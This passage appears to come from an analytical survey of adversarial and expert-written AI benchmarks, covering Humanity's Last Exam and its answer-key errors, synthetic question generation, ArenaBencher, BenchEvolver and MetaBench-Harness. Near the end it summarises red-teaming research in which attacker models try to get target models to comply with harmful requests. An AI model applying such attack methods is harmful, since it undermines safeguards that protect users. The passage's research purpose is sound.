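Only the 90 questions in the lower left meet even a weak version of the definition of an adversarial item. That is 23% of what the writers submitted, so they had to write more than four complete questions for each one that qualified. For 81 of the 184 questions (44%), no human team could give the answer, even though editors had already removed the questions they considered bad. Some of the 81 were probably just hard rather than bad, but an adversarial test is supposed to be easy for people, so those are of little use too.

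Sung and colleagues judged 57% of the trivia experts' questions acceptable, compared with 38% of the college students'. A question submitted by an expert is therefore worth up to 1.5 times as much as one from a student, before counting the time editors save by reading fewer bad ones. Hiring a better writer raises both $w$ and $s$. The later AdvScore paper by Sung and colleagues reports a similar problem with crowdworkers, whose trial questions were often ambiguous or badly formed. For example, one crowdworker asked who led the final siege of Constantinople, a city that was besieged many times.

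Using a faster source model doesn't obviously solve the problem. ChatGPT was too slow to respond as people typed, so the writing screen used smaller models and the passage-finding system DPR. Sung and colleagues take it as encouraging that 65% of the questions defeated both DPR and ChatGPT. But DPR failed on 97% of the questions and ChatGPT on 66%, so if their errors were unrelated, about 64% of the questions would still defeat both. The questions were hard for ChatGPT, but the result doesn't show that writing them to beat DPR helped make them hard.

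### Paying for good questions instead of model errors

A writer who earns money for every model error has a reason to write ambiguous items. Nie and colleagues reduced this incentive by paying the bonus only after other people had confirmed the label. This safeguard depends on the verifiers' accuracy, and two verifiers can make the same mistake as the writer.

Kiela and colleagues hoped that some people would write questions for recognition rather than pay. Dynabench ranked its users by how often they fooled the models, and the team planned to add badges and more game-like features. Volunteers lower the cash cost, but they choose when to work and what to write about, and the ranking rewards them for fooling the model whether or not their questions are natural or useful.

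For the 2023 competition, Sung and colleagues designed a score that rewards the quality of a whole set of questions. They used people's and machines' answers to estimate each question's difficulty for both groups. A team with $n$ questions received

$$\text{Score}=n\cdot\frac{\mu+\kappa+\delta}{3}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap between a question's difficulty for people and for machines, $\kappa$ is how well the questions separate skilled from unskilled answerers, and $\delta$ is how widely their difficulty for people varies. Each is rescaled so that the average team gets zero.

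The idea is good, but the formula has two problems. It uses the absolute size of the gap, so a question that is easy for machines and hard for people scores as high as the reverse. Also, a below-average team has a negative score, so multiplying by $n$ lowers its total further when it writes more questions. A team with an average of −0.5 gets −5 for ten questions and −15 for thirty of the same quality.

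AdvScore fixed the first problem by giving credit only when people do better than machines. It also lowers the score when expert answerers disagree, whereas the earlier score rewarded variety. Neither score could guide the writers as they worked, because each is calculated from many people's answers to the finished questions.

The trivia experts shared $1,100 in gift cards as prizes, or about $6 for each of the 182 questions in the final dataset. That figure is a poor basis for budgeting a new round, because the teams were volunteers and it leaves out most of the time that writers, editors and players put in. The organisers separately paid crowdworkers a little over $10 an hour to supply additional answers.

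### What expert time costs now

Experts' pay has become a large business expense. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor, which hires experts to help train AI models, advertised an average rate of $86 an hour, with postings ranging from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. These rates are for AI training work in general. One of Romero Diaz and colleagues' specialists needed 26 minutes for a success, which would cost about $37 at $86 an hour, before any verification.

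Some companies now recruit specifically for adversarial writing. Uber AI Solutions, for example, has advertised for freelancers to watch video clips and write questions that "stump" large language models. The advertisement lists experience in adversarial writing or model evaluation as preferred, but gives no rate of pay.

Expert items also need expert verifiers. *KoBLEX* (2025), a benchmark of Korean legal questions, paid each legal expert about $75 to revise 20 items and evaluate another 60, which took around two and a half hours. That is about 94 cents per item, and the questions weren't designed to fool a model. If each check in the third round of Adversarial NLI had cost that much instead of the hypothetical 10 cents, verification would have added about $5 to every kept item instead of 53 cents, and it would have cost more than twice as much as writing.

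Even experts are finding fewer errors. One told The Information, for *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* (2025), that he used to come up with three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 couldn't do, but only one or two that stumped its successor, GPT-5. This is one person's recollection, and he was producing training material, not a benchmark. Still, Kiela and colleagues had expected linguists in particular to keep finding errors.

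The article doesn't give his hours or pay. If he worked 20 hours a week at Mercor's average rate, a task that stumped o3 cost roughly $430 to $570, and one that stumped GPT-5 cost $860 to $1,720.

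## Expert exams filtered against frontier models

Benchmark builders who can't pay experts by the hour can offer prizes and public credit instead. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, recruited nearly 1,000 contributors this way for Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in over a hundred academic subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported the first scores in January 2025. A year later, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) gave a fuller account in *Nature*, under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

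### What the exam measures

One question is how many pairs of tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires translating a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script, and hardly anyone could answer both.

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam therefore meet only half the definition of an adversarial item, because most people fail them too. A model that gets the hummingbird question wrong is missing a fact about birds, and the question is not an easy one in disguise. The exam measures expert knowledge and reasoning, so a low score is not evidence of poor robustness.

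It does share its selection step with Adversarial NLI, along with some of the resulting problems.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions. Every question has a short answer that software can grade, and 24% are multiple choice. The organisers say that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself show that a model can do research independently.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

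A contributor submitted a question with its official answer and a worked solution. Four leading models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, then tried to answer it. Text-only questions also had to get past o1-mini and o1-preview.

A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. Suppose six models guess at random on a question with five options. The chance that all six are wrong is $0.8^6$, or 26%, so requiring every model to be wrong would throw out most such questions. Allowing one correct answer raises the chance of passing to 66%.

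When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding more options, and try again.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat the models | 70,000 | – |
| Questions that succeeded and went to reviewers | 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after the first expert review | 6,000 | 46% |
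| Final public set | 2,500 | 42% |

Reviewers with graduate degrees chose questions to review from their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, and its author could improve it in response. In the second round, organisers and trained reviewers approved the best candidates. They kept some of the approved questions private to check whether models had merely learned the public ones. The last percentage in the table leaves out these private questions, so it understates the share of candidates approved.

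The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 per public question, many times what an item in Adversarial NLI cost. But at least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions won no money, and their contributors got only the chance of co-authorship on the paper.

The $200 also leaves out nearly all the labour. There were 28 attempts for every public question. Even if each took only ten minutes, they would add up to almost five hours of expert time, worth about $400 at the average rate Mercor advertised in early 2026, before counting the reviewers' time.

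### How long the exam stayed hard

In January 2025, o1 had the best score on the full exam, 8.0%, but it was one of the models used to filter the questions. It could score above zero mainly because models' answers vary between runs, so it sometimes got a question right that it had failed during filtering. The organisers acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design, and they warn against reading small changes near zero as progress. Phang and colleagues had already advised benchmark builders never to treat a low score from a model used for filtering as evidence that a test is hard.

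Scores from two models not used in the filtering are better evidence. Phan and colleagues reported that, on the text-only questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o3-mini 13.4%. So the exam was hard for the models of the time, including DeepSeek-R1, whose developer's models the organisers had not used for filtering.

| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 (a filtering model) | 8.0% | All questions, no tools |
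| January 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% | Text-only questions, no tools |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | All questions, no tools |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | Text-only questions, average of five attempts |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The exam lost most of its difficulty in under two years. Phan and colleagues had written that scores above 50% were plausible by the end of 2025, which was a little early for models working without tools.

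These scores aren't directly comparable, because the test conditions changed. Tools, usually web search and the ability to run code, can help a great deal on an exam of obscure facts and long calculations. To remove questions that a search could answer, the organisers looked for ones that models got right only with search, checked them by hand and deleted those whose answers were easy to find. But they used search systems from the GPT-4o era, and a 2026 model can follow a much longer trail of sources.

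The questions and answers have also been public since early 2025. The *Nature* paper lists models released after that date separately, because their developers had access to the exam. A later model may have been trained on some of the answers, and a model with web search may find them during the test unless the tester blocks the pages that contain them.

The organisers also grouped the answers of six reasoning models by length. Accuracy rose steadily with each doubling in length, up to about 16,000 tokens (pieces of words), and then fell. Models probably write most about the questions that are hardest for them, so the fall doesn't prove that longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

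### Why the filter collects wrong answers

A question with the wrong official answer has a good chance of passing the filter, because the software marks the models' correct answers wrong. This can happen without any bad intent from the expert who wrote the question, who may never notice the mistake.

Let $e$ be the share of attempts with a wrong official answer, and $p$ the share of all attempts that get past the models. If the models almost never match a wrong answer, nearly all the faulty questions get through, and their share of the surviving questions is

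$$\frac{e}{p}$$

About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts for Humanity's Last Exam passed the filter, so $p$ was about 19%. If a hypothetical 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys, about 27% of the surviving questions would have them. This calculation treats each attempt as a separate question, although contributors sometimes revised a question and tried again. Shirali and colleagues derived the same accumulation of label noise for dynamic benchmarks in general.

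When six models all give the same answer and the contributor gives a different one, the contributor may well be wrong, but the filter counted these cases as successes.

The expert review should have caught such mistakes, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full. Many questions were so specialised that full verification would have taken too long, and reviewers mainly judged whether a question met the guidelines. In Adversarial NLI, by contrast, each verifier labelled the item independently, which takes less than a minute for a sentence about melee weapons but could take days for a research-level chemistry question.

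### The chemistry and biology audit

In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, checked the exam's chemistry and biology answers against published literature. Its auditors used human review and AI analysis, and judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. They blamed the review process, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question, and released a smaller set of questions that had passed their checks.

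The organisers replied in *Nature* with their own figures. Before release, they had recruited students from top American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions in full. The first sample revealed common faults, such as open-ended questions and answers that depended on rounding, and the organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam. After the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be between 10% and 20%.

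A separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts per question, found about 18% disagreement. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. The organisers conclude that an audit needs several reviewers and a reply from the author.

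This is a fair point about method, and it probably explains part of the gap. But an author with a prize or a co-authorship at stake is not neutral when helping to reach a consensus.

The organisers' other defence is weaker. They say some questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which outsiders can rarely confirm from the literature. But they also promise in the same paper that each question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If only the contributor can confirm an answer, nobody else can tell whether a model that gives a different one is wrong.

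Even by the lowest of these estimates, the answer key is doubtful for 15% of the questions, which is more than the 8% that the best early model got right.

### A repair of the whole exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. The team works at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, its official answer and its worked solution, and several models each attempted it eight times. The team's own experts made the final decision. Two independent groups of experts then proposed repairs for the faulty questions, under the rule that a repair must not change what a question was meant to test.

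The team approved 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. More of the exam was sound than the 27% approved unchanged, because many corrections affected only the worked solution, which isn't scored. Many of the uncertain questions were in physics, engineering and the humanities, where the team often couldn't settle whether an answer was right.

One corrected question concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes each next token $t$, and the target model accepts it with probability

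$$r=\min\left(1,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(t)}{P_{\text{draft}}(t)}\right)$$

The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model is used in both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the answer is exactly 1. The official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips produce slightly different rounding errors in the two roles. A model that understood the algorithm would have been marked wrong, which is how the question could get through the filter.

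One chemistry question gave the combined mass of three protein molecules and three lipids and asked the solver to identify the lipid. The masses in the original question were wrong, so no lipid fitted. With the correct masses, the lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which matches cardiolipin.

Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs and tabulated results for seven, five of which appear below. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or official answer changed.

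| Model | All, original | All, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The table also shows roughly how many questions had faults that affected scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 points overall, so the changed questions must be about 26% of the total. The gains for most of the other models imply nearly the same figure.

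On the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not change, GPT-5.2 therefore scored about 40% and Grok about 24%. Both did much better on the repaired questions, scoring 52.5% and 43.1%. One would expect this gap if many of the faulty questions were never especially hard and had passed the filter because of their faults.

Another possible explanation is that the team used models to find suspicious answers and suggest repairs, which may have pulled the new answer key towards the answers models tend to produce. Experts made the final decisions, and Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max gained no more than competing models, so there is no sign that the team favoured its own model, although a bias towards models in general would be harder to detect.

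The errors barely affected the ranking. All seven tabulated models kept their order, except that the repairs separated two that had been tied. The errors did distort the gaps between models, and correcting them cut Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9. Anyone using the exam in early 2026 would have picked the same best model with either answer key, but with the original key they would have misjudged how far models were from expert knowledge by 8 to 12 points.

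The errors also made the models look more overconfident than they were. Each model states its confidence in its answers, and calibration error measures how far that confidence departs from its accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. In many cases, it had apparently stated high confidence in a right answer that the key marked wrong.

### How close 74.2% is to the maximum

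If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly can score only about 85%. Zhai and colleagues' repairs suggest a lower maximum, near 79%. A perfect model would match the original key on the 74% of questions that needed no change, and it would gain about 5 points more if it matched the key on 20% of the rest, as the best of the seven tabulated models did.

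Both limits are rough. Some of the faults were only in formatting, and a strong model could still answer those questions correctly. The organisers also launched a bug bounty after the first release to find and remove errors in the public questions. Still, Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% may be only 5 to 11 points below the highest score the original answer key allows. That gap is too small to show much about the next generation of models.

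### Rolling and Diamond

In the *Nature* paper, the organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting and extending, so that researchers could switch to it once noise kept models' scores from rising further. They could draw on thousands more questions that contributors had sent in after the first release.

Regular updates would turn a static exam into something like a dynamic benchmark. But if the organisers choose new questions because current models fail them, they will again favour questions whose official answers are wrong, unless someone solves each new question independently.

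The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides it into 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. The firm, which tests models independently, gives each model one attempt per question without tools. Another language model then checks whether the answer matches the official one.

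In October 2026, the firm's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three points either way. The six-point gap between this score and Fable's 74.2% on the full exam is weak evidence of a difference between the two models, because the questions and the access to tools both differed.

Splitting the questions into knowledge and reasoning is useful because a model that lacks an obscure fact needs different improvements from one that makes a mistake in a proof. But HLE-Diamond is public, like the original exam, so future models may learn its answers during training.

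## Language models as writers of the harder tests

Once models have learned the answers to a public test such as HLE-Diamond, somebody has to write new questions, and language models can do that far faster than experts. The most cautious projects use language models only to supply training data, while people still write every test item. The most ambitious have language models write, check and select the whole test.

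### Machine-written questions for training

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, started from the 30,000 training questions that people had written for *Beat the AI*. They used these and 10,000 SQuAD questions to teach BART, a language model that generates text, to write similar ones. Their method has four steps:

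1. Take a passage from Wikipedia.
2. Have one model pick out phrases that could be answers.
3. Have BART write a question for each phrase.
4. Have six copies of a question-answering model answer it. If at least five give the intended answer, keep the question. Otherwise, if at least two copies agree with each other, make their answer the official one. If no two agree, discard the question.

BART's questions were fluent but sometimes made no sense. One passage describes how Derek Jacobi and then John Simm played the Master, a villain in *Doctor Who*. Given Jacobi as the intended answer, one version of BART generated the question "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?", although Simm never played the Doctor. In samples of 30 questions, 93% were valid when BART was trained on both ordinary and adversarial questions, but only 77% when it was trained on adversarial questions alone.

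The fourth step makes these questions unsuitable for an adversarial test, because it keeps the ones that models agree on, but they worked well as training data. In a randomised trial, crowdworkers wrote new questions against several versions of RoBERTa. They beat the version trained on human-written questions 17.6% of the time, and the version that had also trained on 315,000 synthetic questions only 8.8% of the time. Adding another 1.5 million synthetic questions made the model easier to beat, raising the figure to 12.3%.

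The workers earned 20 cents per question and another 50 cents for each verified error. At those rates, a verified error cost about $1.64 against the first version and $2.77 against the second, not counting the expert's time to check it. Synthetic training data therefore makes the next human-written test more expensive.

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tried a similar approach on natural language inference. They trained T5, another text-generating model, on the 16,900 human-written items from the first round of Adversarial NLI. In the simpler of their two methods, T5 receives a passage and a label and writes a hypothesis to match. In the other, a small classifier steers T5 word by word so that the hypothesis keeps the intended label.

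The second method often recombined human-written items. For example, T5 combined a statement about population growth in Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

Sinha and colleagues then trained BERT on the human items plus the synthetic ones and tested it on all three human-written rounds. They also labelled 100 synthetic items from each method by hand.

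| Added to the human items | Correctly labelled | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler's word swaps | 51% | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Simple imitation | 39% | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitation steered by a classifier | 78% | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

On the later rounds, imitation raised BERT's score from about chance (33%) to 6–10 points above it. Both methods did much worse when T5 imitated ordinary NLI data instead of the human examples. About 1,000 human examples were enough for simple imitation to improve BERT on both later rounds, while 500 helped only on round 3.

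Simple imitation produced the wrong label 61% of the time, but training on its examples still made BERT more robust. A perfect model would score only 39% on a test with labels that inaccurate. Training can tolerate errors that would ruin a test, so good results with synthetic training data don't show that a language model can also write the test. Sinha and colleagues also didn't have anyone attack the improved BERT. The later rounds consist of earlier attacks on other models, and new writers might have found new weaknesses.

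### Suggestions that people can edit

The team that trained BART to write questions then gave crowdworkers such a generator to use while writing their own. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) let workers highlight an answer in a passage and ask for a suggested question, which they could accept, edit or ignore. In some versions, the software also suggested the answer.

The source model was an ELECTRA trained on synthetic questions. Workers without suggestions beat it with only 1.86% of their questions, even though they earned a bonus for each verified error. The table compares these workers with others whose suggestions came from a generator trained on the *Beat the AI* questions. "Hardest first" means the software first offered the questions on which ELECTRA's answer was furthest from the intended one.

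| Help for the writer | Median time per question | Verified error rate | Time per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 seconds | 1.86% | 81 minutes |
| Questions, hardest first | 63.9 seconds | 6.30% | 21 minutes |
| Answers and questions, most probable first | 38.5 seconds | 5.63% | 16 minutes |
| Answers and questions, hardest first | 44.2 seconds | 9.46% | 11 minutes |

The paper's headline figures, a 37.4% reduction in time and a fivefold rise in the error rate, come from different versions of the tool. But the version in the last row achieved most of both and cut the time per verified error by a factor of seven.

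When the hardest suggestions come first, ELECTRA already gets many of them wrong before the worker edits them, sometimes because the question itself is faulty. The worker's job is then closer to repairing questions than inventing them. Three other people still checked every question, and their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss's kappa of 0.46).

The assisted questions were also good training data for some purposes. The best versions raised a model's F1 by 6.1 points on the *Beat the AI* questions written against BERT and by 3.8 on those written against RoBERTa. On a collection of datasets from other sources, however, none of the 18 assisted versions beat the average F1 of 58.8 achieved with unassisted adversarial questions, possibly because suggestions draw writers towards the kinds of questions the generator tends to produce.

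### People and a language model on the same task

A language model writing the items alone may miss weaknesses that people would find. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) compared people with a model in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. They asked 330 people and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to rewrite short personal stories to change the verdict of a classifier that judges whether a story is true or made up. The classifier judged 78% of ordinary stories correctly.

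Each writer had up to ten tries at one story, and saw the classifier's confidence after each one. The new version had to keep the meaning and stay within 20 words of the original's length.

| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True stories that the classifier came to judge made up | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Made-up stories that it came to judge true | 52.7% | 90.6% |

Llama also needed fewer tries to reach its best result on the made-up stories, averaging 2.4 compared with 4.2 for people. But it changed every story in much the same way, whatever the goal. Its versions had longer, more complex sentences and fewer words about thinking, both of which made the classifier more likely to judge a story true. People used more words about thinking when they wanted a story to seem made up, and fewer when they wanted it to seem true.

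Some of Llama's success came from rewriting alone. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it simply to paraphrase the made-up stories, without mentioning deception, the classifier labeled 35.4% of the results as true. With the adversarial instruction, it labeled 53.8% as true after one try.

A test written by Llama would therefore have consisted almost entirely of made-up stories that the classifier labels as true. It would have missed the classifier's tendency to label true stories as made up, which people exposed in half their attempts.

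Llama preserved meaning better than the human writers did. Another 349 people rated how well the stories fitted summaries of the originals. The human versions fitted less well than the originals, so the researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated of the 293 human versions. They didn't need to do this for Llama's versions, though they had already dropped 52 of its 330 attempts for being too short. Llama's versions are a clear advance on the automatic word swaps used in AdvGLUE, most of which failed the checks.

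The study used one classifier and one language model, which received no worked examples, so a newer or better-instructed model might do well in both directions. The stories are also not fully adversarial items, because people can barely tell true stories from made-up ones.

### Rewriting a benchmark against several models

ArenaBencher leaves the writing entirely to a language model. It takes an existing benchmark and replaces each item with a harder one that is supposed to test the same skill. In the version that Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ArenaBencher*, tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o did both the writing and the checking:

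1. GPT-4o describes the skill that the item tests, such as arithmetic in several steps.
2. It writes five new versions of the item, each with an answer.
3. Acting as a judge, it rejects versions with a wrong answer or a different aim.
4. Three models, drawn from a pool of six, attempt the remaining versions. The software ranks these by how badly the three models do on average.
5. The three hardest versions become examples for GPT-4o's next attempt. After three passes, the hardest version replaces the original item.

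Using several models is meant to reveal weaknesses they share and avoid penalising a single source model. Liu and colleagues applied the method to GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and a set of harmful requests. The six models were small, with one to seven billion parameters.

The new versions were much harder. On GSM8K, the best model's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 58.6%, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 74.1% to 26.4%. The top score on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.6% to 53.0%. Harmful requests succeeded 9 to 24 percentage points more often, depending on the model. Feedback from three models made the tests harder than feedback from one model, and the top GSM8K score with one was 63.7%.

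Three mathematically trained annotators reviewed 100 of the new GSM8K items and judged 96 correct and 95 true to the original aim. That is accurate enough to test these models, because the best one failed 41% of the items and the 4% that were faulty could account for at most a tenth of its failures. If a much stronger model scored 95%, faulty items could account for most of its errors.

Liu and colleagues also report that the updates are fair and separate the models better. By their own definitions, an update cannot improve both. If $A_k$ is the accuracy of model $k$, $\bar A$ is the average and $K$ is the number of models, then

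$$\text{Separability}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}|A_k-\bar A|,\qquad \text{Fairness}=1-\text{Separability}$$

The paper defines fairness through error counts, but a model's error rate is one minus its accuracy, so error rates and accuracies have the same spread across models. The published figures for fairness and separability therefore add up to 100% in every case, apart from rounding. A test on which every model scored zero would be perfectly fair by this definition. With feedback from three models, separability fell on all three benchmarks, for instance from 15.2% to 12.2% on GSM8K.

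The study tested only the six models that gave the feedback, so it cannot show whether the test is fair in the more useful sense, which is whether it favours models that played no part in selecting the items. GPT-4o is also far more capable than any of those six, so the results don't show whether an older model can write a test for a newer one.

### Changing the solution first

Programming problems allow a stricter check, because a computer can run the solution. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a system from the University of California, Berkeley, and Tsinghua University that uses this to make solved problems harder. It represents a problem as

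$$I=(S,C,T,E)$$

where $S$ is the statement, $C$ a reference solution, $T$ a set of hidden tests and $E$ the software that runs them. A language model asked for a harder problem would normally write a new statement and then look for a solution, which may not exist. BenchEvolver works in the other direction:

$$C\longrightarrow C'\longrightarrow I'=(S',C',T',E)$$

The language model first changes the solution $C$ into a new program $C'$ that needs a better method. It then writes a problem statement and tests to match, with expected outputs that come from running $C'$. Suppose the original problem asks for the largest number in a list, and the new one asks for the largest number in any given stretch of the list while the numbers keep changing. Scanning the whole list each time would be too slow, so the old solution no longer works.

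To check the result, the system has models write a slow but simple program and work out the answers to the public examples, both from the statement alone. If these disagree with $C'$, something is wrong with the statement, the solution or the tests, and the system repairs or discards the problem. Finally, the models that the problem is meant to challenge attempt it several times. The system accepts the problem only if they do worse than on the original, and it records what worked and what failed to guide later changes.

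The researchers compared three versions of the method on 65 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the new problems in each case.

| Method | Hard problems that yielded an accepted version | Accepted versions judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Statement first | 6 of 20 | 79.3% |
| Solution first, no record of past attempts | 9 of 20 | 86.2% |
| Full BenchEvolver | 12 of 20 | 97.7% |

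When other language models wrote the versions, 90–97% of those accepted were valid. The range was 89–98% for SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, but the system had to use a weaker check there because slow, simple programs are harder to write for such tasks. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced all the LiveCodeBench validity figures.

The team then built a larger set of problems and tested eight models. The table shows selected results for new versions of 43 hard problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these versions, which had to challenge GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro itself.

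| Model | Original problems | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.1% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.7% | 23.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.4% | 58.6% |
| Average of all eight models | 87.0% | 45.7% |

Selection accounts for part of the drop. The team started with problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 usually solved, then kept new versions that those two models often failed. Qwen 3.7 Max, which was not used in the selection, rose from last of the eight models to second. That looks like the source-model penalty again. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro was not used either, and its score fell the most, so the new problems are also harder.

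Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 43% of the time on problems it had written itself. It is easier to write a problem that fits a known solution than to find the solution from the problem's description.

The new problems also test different knowledge. Six expert competitive programmers reviewed 207 of them and found that the number of algorithm and data structure types had risen from 19 to 30. Almost every chain of new problems required at least one type that the original problem did not. Like Humanity's Last Exam, the new problems measure expertise rather than robustness.

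BenchEvolver can also supply problems for the training step of the loop. The team had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, write harder versions of problems it could already solve, then trained it on the original and new problems together. On 80 hard problems held out of training, its accuracy rose from 40.0% to 48.7%, compared with 45.1% after training on the original problems alone. The 3.6-point gap between the two trained versions is about three problems, and both versions' scores come from the point in training with the best test score. The team ran only one round.

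### Rewriting the program that writes the test

The methods described so far follow fixed procedures. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' *MetaBench-Harness* (2026), a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, also rewrites the procedure. It studies earlier versions of the program that generates the benchmark, along with their questions and scores, and proposes changes. The aim is a test that is hard for two chosen models and also separates their scores.

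Five rounds of feedback turned AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics questions, into a harder test. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had no part in the process, scored 90.0% on the original and 32.2% on the new version. The feedback was necessary. When Chen and colleagues had Claude write new questions without it, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored 100%.

The results on programming were less impressive. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4's score had halved, from 58.6% to 29.3%, but the test had become no harder for Claude Sonnet 5, the model writing it, which scored 83.9%, compared with 83.5% on the original problems.

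Many of the questions were also poor. Claude Opus 5 judged whether each one was reasonable, tested the intended ability and had reliable marking. In the final round, 70% met all three criteria, but the average across all rounds was below 50%. These criteria are broader than BenchEvolver's validity check, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Some questions drifted far from the originals. One began as a task to construct a list of numbers that satisfied an equation, but by the ninth round the task was to find an input that would get past a faulty checking program.

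### Whether a weaker writer can still find failures

Renewing a benchmark requires today's models or people to find the failures of a model that may be more capable than they are. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) studied this problem in safety testing, where an attacker model tries to get a target model to comply with harmful requests. The study tested over 600 attacker-target pairs and measured each model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects.

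More capable attackers succeeded more often, but success fell sharply once the target was the more capable of the two. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the success rate, $\delta$ is the attacker's capability minus the target's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. If the attacker stays the same, every equal gain in the target's capability reduces the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose each gain halves the odds and the attacker starts with a success rate of 80%. The rate then falls to 67%, 50%, 33% and 20%.

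A human writer of fixed ability is in the same position. Panfilov and colleagues use an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% to represent human ability and forecast that people's success will keep falling as models improve. Models' falling error rates on human-written benchmarks fit this forecast.

But a person's ability to find failures can change, and one exam score is a crude measure of it. The specialists in Romero Diaz and colleagues' study improved greatly with practice, and the suggestions in Bartolo and colleagues' study made crowdworkers five times as successful. A target model's resistance to attacks also depends on more than its general capability, since four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted.

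Getting a model to break its safety rules is also different from finding a problem it can't solve. An attacker has to get past a target that may recognise the attack. A model writing programming problems can start from a solution, propose many variations and let a computer check the answers, so it doesn't have to solve the finished problem itself.

BenchEvolver provides some evidence that weaker models can use this approach to write a test that a stronger model partly fails, which is what a renewed benchmark needs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote new versions of 23 medium problems, and only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini were used to select them. The much stronger GPT-5.5 solved all the originals but only 80% of the 35 new versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 100% to 78.6%.

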